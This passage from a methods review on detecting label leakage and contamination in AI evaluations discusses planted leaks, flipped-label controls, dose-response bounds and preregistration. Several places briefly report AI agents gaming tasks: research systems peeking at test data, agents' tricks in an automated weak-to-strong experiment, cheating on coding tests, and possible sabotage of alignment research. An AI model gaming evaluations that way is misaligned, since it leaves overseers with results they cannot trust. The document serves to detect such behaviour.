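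*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) reports that tuning on few labels improved test results on all four of its datasets. But an experiment described as using no labels can't use any for tuning.

Researchers can choose training settings without target labels by fixing the number of training steps in advance, stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaks, or selecting by training loss. For example, one method that Wen and colleagues' agents devised runs CCS on every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest loss. Researchers can also tune on a different, labeled dataset and then freeze the settings. This can't reveal individual answers on the target dataset, but it can reveal a general labeling rule if the same kind of people rated both datasets.

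These rules usually give lower scores. They also can't make researchers forget which settings did well the last time they used a dataset.

### One score, on new questions

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that once a test result influences another decision, the test data becomes part of development. The strictest remedy is to score the test set only once. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, froze every setting and then scored its test set once. Nine of the thirteen outcomes that the researchers had specified in writing came out exactly as specified.

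If an experiment needs more than one score, the researcher can limit how much each score reveals about the labels. Accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 1,001 possible values, so each submission reveals at most 10 bits. Rounding to the nearest five points leaves 21 values, or about 4.4 bits. It also hides the effect of flipping a single answer, unless the score is next to a rounding boundary. An agent could search for such a boundary, so rounding works best together with a limit on submissions.

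Questions written after a model's training cutoff can't be in its pretraining corpus. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes one example, GSM1k, a set of new school mathematics problems that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and others scored about the same. New questions are expensive to write, and a small difference in difficulty between the old and new sets can look like memorisation or hide it. New questions also don't exclude rule-level leakage.

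Comparing old and new material gives little evidence about leakage when the sample is small. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) compares how well AI agents reproduced social-science papers from before and after their training cutoff. It finds no significant difference, but its sample was too small to exclude leakage.

Rewording old questions takes less work but may not be enough to exclude leakage. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 GSM8K questions with their answers. Compared with questions that were not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. About 76% of the effect therefore remained after rewording (interval 50% to 113%). An audit that compares accuracy on the old and new wording would detect only the remaining 6 points.

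In contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their contaminated models scored close to zero on rephrased problems. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost nothing unaided, so they could only reproduce memorised answers. The models in the GSM8K experiment had at least a billion parameters and could already do some mathematics, which probably helped them recognise rephrased problems. Strong students are more like the GSM8K models, so they need to be tested on new problems rather than rephrased ones.

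### Rewriting the code

A second team that writes its own code is unlikely to repeat the first team's bugs, but it will repeat a leak in the data if it uses the same files, or a leak in the method if it follows the same description. For example, the separate reimplementation of ICM did not expose the leak in ICM's consistency rule.

Shared tools can also spread one error across many teams. In a check that takes minutes, Schaeffer and colleagues gave a widely used scoring program the benchmark's own reference solutions, all of which it should have marked correct. It marked only about 70% of them correct.

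A reimplementation should also retrain the models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a reproduction in which a large effect held up on one trained model under careful controls and a design fixed in advance. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the model, and also when they changed how they ran the original one.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a condition in which a method without access to leaked labels must fail. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks in biomedical models, uses simulated outcomes unrelated to the inputs, so any score above chance must come from the leak that the researchers injected. ICM's sun-poem test was also a negative control.

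Another control is to corrupt some labels deliberately. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) randomly flips 20% or 30% of the validation and test labels to test whether AI research systems peek at test data. With 20% flipped, a method that predicts every true label correctly matches only 80% of the stored labels, so a score well above 80% is evidence of peeking.

That threshold is too high to catch a mediocre method that peeks a little, but the flipped labels allow a more sensitive test. Suppose an honest method gets a share $a$ of yes-or-no questions right. It agrees with a share $a$ of the unflipped labels and $1-a$ of the flipped ones, so the two shares add up to 1. If a leak of the stored labels settles a random share $\lambda$ of the items, the sum becomes

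$$\big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)a\big] + \big[\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-a)\big] = 1 + \lambda$$

The amount by which the two agreement rates add up to more than 100% is the size of the leak, whatever the method's accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have flipped labels, the method is right 70% of the time, and the leak is 10%. The method then agrees with 73% of the unflipped labels and 37% of the flipped ones, for a sum of 110%. Its overall agreement is 66%, far below the 80% threshold. With this many questions, the estimate of the leak is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 17%.

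A test that randomly flips labels works only if the researcher flips them before anyone uses them to sort or filter the data. It also detects only item-level leakage, since random flips don't change the rule behind the correct answers.

### Planted leaks

A negative control that shows no leakage is reassuring only if the test could have detected a leak. A researcher can check this by planting a leak of known size and repeating the test.

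A planted leak may fail to raise accuracy. In one experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained a model on multiple-choice science questions that ended with the correct letter, such as "Answer: A." Their scoring program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option, without showing the letters. The training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as if the model had learned the answers, but accuracy on the leaked questions dropped by 18 points. The model had mostly learned to favour whichever option came first.

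The researchers had decided beforehand to interpret the other results only if the leak raised accuracy by at least five points relative to unleaked questions. It did not, so they ended the experiment. When they leaked the text of the correct option instead, the relative gain was 49 points. Without the first check, they might have reported that their audit had found no contamination in a contaminated model.

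Planted effects also show that a strict test can miss real effects. Opoku and Banahene's rule for declaring contamination almost never gave a false alarm, but in simulated audits of 200 questions it detected a ten-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% of the time on the science questions. A simpler interval detected it at least 96% of the time, but could not distinguish prior exposure from a difference in difficulty between the old and new wordings.

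### The dose-response bound

By planting leaks of several sizes, a researcher can estimate how much damage an undetected leak could do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add a known dose of label information to data that is as clean as possible, and repeat with larger doses.
2. At each dose, measure how much the student's accuracy rises and how often the audit detects the leak.
3. Find the smallest dose $d^*$ at and above which the audit succeeds at least 95% of the time.
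4. If the same audit finds nothing in the real data, take the largest gain at any dose up to $d^*$ as the most that a hidden leak is likely to have contributed.

For a gain curve $G(d)$, a supervisor accuracy $w$ and a ceiling accuracy $c$, a leak that reaches only the student can have raised the PGR by at most about

$$\frac{\max_{d \le d^*} G(d)}{c - w}$$

Suppose the results look like this:

| Share of test answers leaked | Audit detects the leak | Student's accuracy rises by |
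|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% of the time | 0.7 points |
| 5% | 60% of the time | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 96% of the time | 3.4 points |

Here $d^*$ is 10%. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, an undetected leak could add about 0.17 to the PGR. If the reported PGR were 0.30, a leak of this kind would leave at least 0.13 unexplained. A more careful calculation would use the upper confidence limit for each gain instead of the estimate.

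The researcher has to measure scores across the full range of leakage, because the relationship may not be linear. Schaeffer and colleagues trained separate models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped to the ceiling at around 100. The test loss was much more sensitive and fell noticeably after a single copy. An audit based on loss could therefore detect amounts of leakage too small to affect the score, which is ideal for this bound.

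Doses are also hard to compare across training set-ups. Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh text diluted the effect. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026), eight copies within one pass through the data left a detectable trace in one forecasting model, while a single copy repeated over ten passes did not. In another model, exact copies left no detectable trace at any dose. In a case like that $d^*$ doesn't exist, so a clean audit can't put an upper bound on the amount of leakage.

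An existing leak can distort the curve as well. If the student's 66% already includes a 10% leak, its true accuracy is 62.2% and the leak adds 3.8 points, but planting another 10% on top adds only 3.4. Rule-level leakage distorts the curve much more. A student that has already learned what raters like gains nothing from planted leaks that teach the same thing, so the curve is flat and leaks look harmless. This is why the first step requires clean data. The bound also covers only leaks that resemble the planted ones.

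### A proposed protocol for generative finetuning

Nobody has run the following proposed experiment. It is meant to settle whether generative finetuning helps a student model use what it already knows or teaches it what good answers look like, a question Burns and colleagues left open.

Before collecting any ratings, the researchers write new prompts, generate all the completions and freeze them. The test prompts are separate from the training prompts, and both responses in each test pair come from the same model, so that authorship can't predict the winner. No model writes both test responses and training text. A small base model, trained on true preferences for a separate set of pairs, produces one set of weak labels for all arms.

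**Arms.** The students differ only in the text they read before they train on the weak labels. All the texts are equally long.

| Arm | Extra text |
|---|---|
| None | No extra step |
| Unrelated | Ordinary prose on other subjects |
| Weak | Completions by the weak supervisor's base model |
| Own | Completions by the student's own base model |
| Strong | Completions by a stronger chatbot trained on human preferences |
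| Planted | The "Own" text, with 10%, 30% or 100% of the completions replaced by ones that a separate group of raters picked as the best of four |

As a negative control, another group of students reads the "Strong" text and then trains on labels assigned by coin toss instead of weak labels. Their accuracy should average 50% over many seeds. A higher average would mean that true labels are leaking through the code or the choice of checkpoint.

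Every student trains for the same number of training steps, and the researchers choose learning rates by how well the students' predictions agree with held-out weak labels. They score the students on the test set only once. The main result is the student's accuracy, because the weak labels are identical in every arm. In a second analysis, the researchers also apply the extra step to the supervisor and ceiling models and report the performance gap recovered (PGR).

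**Predictions.** The explanations differ in two comparisons:

| Explanation | "Own" against "Unrelated" | "Strong" against "Own" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant text helps the student use what it knows | "Own" is better | About equal |
| The stronger model's text carries the information | About equal | "Strong" is better |
| Both | "Own" is better | "Strong" is better |
| Any extra training helps | About equal | About equal |

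The "Strong" arm might do better for a reason other than leakage, such as clearer writing. This doesn't matter for a claim about oversight, because the overseer has no stronger model to copy from. The "Weak" arm shows whether even poor completions are enough.

If generative finetuning adds 0.15 to the PGR and the gap is 20 points, the experiment needs to detect a 3-point difference in accuracy. Suppose each arm has ten seeds, accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and there are 10,000 test pairs, on 10% of which only one arm is right. The difference between two arms would then have a standard error of about 0.55 points.

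The experiment counts as evidence against leakage only if it meets three conditions. First, "Own" must clearly beat "Unrelated". Second, the 95% interval for the advantage of "Strong" over "Own" must lie entirely below 1.5 points, which is half the expected effect. Third, the fully planted text must clearly beat "Own", since otherwise the experiment couldn't have detected this kind of leak. If the source of the text makes no difference, the second condition would hold nearly 80% of the time.

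Even this result would not rule out leakage through pretraining. Using a base model with a public training corpus would at least let others search that corpus for the prompts and for chatbot transcripts.

### Whether strict removal asks too much

One objection to testing a model with no relevant pretraining is that weak-to-strong training is supposed to draw on what a model learned in pretraining, so the experiment would remove what it should measure. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats this training as eliciting latent knowledge rather than teaching new abilities, and Burns and colleagues have some evidence for this view. A simple probe trained on true labels predicted the right answer from a student's activations 72% of the time. After the student had trained on weak labels only, a new probe of the same kind reached 78%, which suggests that the training made existing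 knowledge easier to find. The experiment would also test a kind of model that nobody will ever deploy.

The objection is sound against removing all human knowledge of a subject, but much weaker against removing ratings, text filtered by ratings and text from stronger models, because the overseer in question wouldn't have these either. Its force also depends on how much the removal lowers performance. Oliver and colleagues pretrained a classifier on ImageNet and then finetuned it on a smaller image dataset, with an error of 12.09%. When they removed the 252 ImageNet categories that resembled those in the smaller dataset, the error rose only to 12.91%.

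If researchers disagree about which version is realistic, it is better to run both. If a method gains 3 points with all the data and 2 points after strict removal, only one point depends on the disputed information. If the gain falls from 3 points to zero, the removal may have destroyed either a leak or useful practice material, and distinguishing them requires arms like the ones above.

Burns and colleagues also suggest checking realism by having people with limited abilities, such as third-grade children, supervise a strong model. These supervisors would make human mistakes, but pretraining leakage would remain.

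### Preregistered alignment measurements

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the analysis and the rule for deciding between outcomes before seeing the results. This prevents test scores from influencing the researcher's choice of analysis. It also makes the study less flexible, since anything learned along the way counts only as exploration.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, preregistered measurements of how the computing power needed to correct a model grows with its size $N$. If it grows as $N^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1, correction takes less computing power per parameter as models grow. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for stated preferences such as seeking power. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but the interval was too wide to support a conclusion, and the preregistered rule allowed the result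 "undetermined".

The registration also made later changes visible. The only registered sycophancy run on the largest model suggested that correction had suddenly become much harder. Canale added two more runs, listed as a deviation from the registration, and the apparent jump in difficulty disappeared.

Preregistration doesn't remove contamination from the data. Canale, for example, measured false answers with TruthfulQA and did not check for contamination. The untrained models' error rate fell from 53% to 12% as model size increased, so the largest models needed little correction to reach the 10% target. Memorised answers could partly explain this drop. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, $\alpha$ rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

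*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows the value of separating predictions from exploratory results. It studies reinforcement learning with automatic checks that accept some wrong solutions. The researchers fixed three criteria before collecting any data from a second model family, and all three were met. An exploratory result about test performance did not replicate, going from +1.6 points in the first family to −1.4 in the second.

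Other papers preregister only some of their experiments. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), on safety interventions in 16 languages, preregistered three of its four studies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) preregistered four of its five experiments and keeps a full log of deviations. It discloses that the analysis rules for the fifth were set after data collection had begun.

### Errors that nobody detects

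All these designs rely on someone noticing that a leakage route exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this will get harder as AI agents take over alignment research, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

One argument starts from tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether an experiment measures what matters. Agents trained on human approval will make mistakes on these tasks, and the mistakes that survive will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but in alignment research the later result could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

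Even if every paper is sound by itself, ten papers that share a hidden assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Agents with the same weights and training data will share many assumptions. Wen and colleagues' nine agents also exchanged findings and code, so their agreement does not count as nine independent replications. If ten weak-to-strong studies use the same leaky dataset, averaging their PGRs will reduce random error but not the bias from the leak.

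The argument is mostly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors that people caught, such as false proofs and cheating on coding tests, but undetected errors are hard to count. The automated weak-to-strong experiment supports both sides, since the researchers failed to predict the agents' tricks but found several of them afterwards. They found them partly because the task had known answers, which research on more capable models will often lack.

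Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on completed research that is newer than their training data, so that the experimenters know the right conclusion but the agents don't. They also propose that one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by agents, tries to find them, which amounts to planting a leak on a larger scale. For label leakage, the first team could secretly add rating-filtered text to one of several otherwise clean experiments and record how often the second team identifies the contaminated one.
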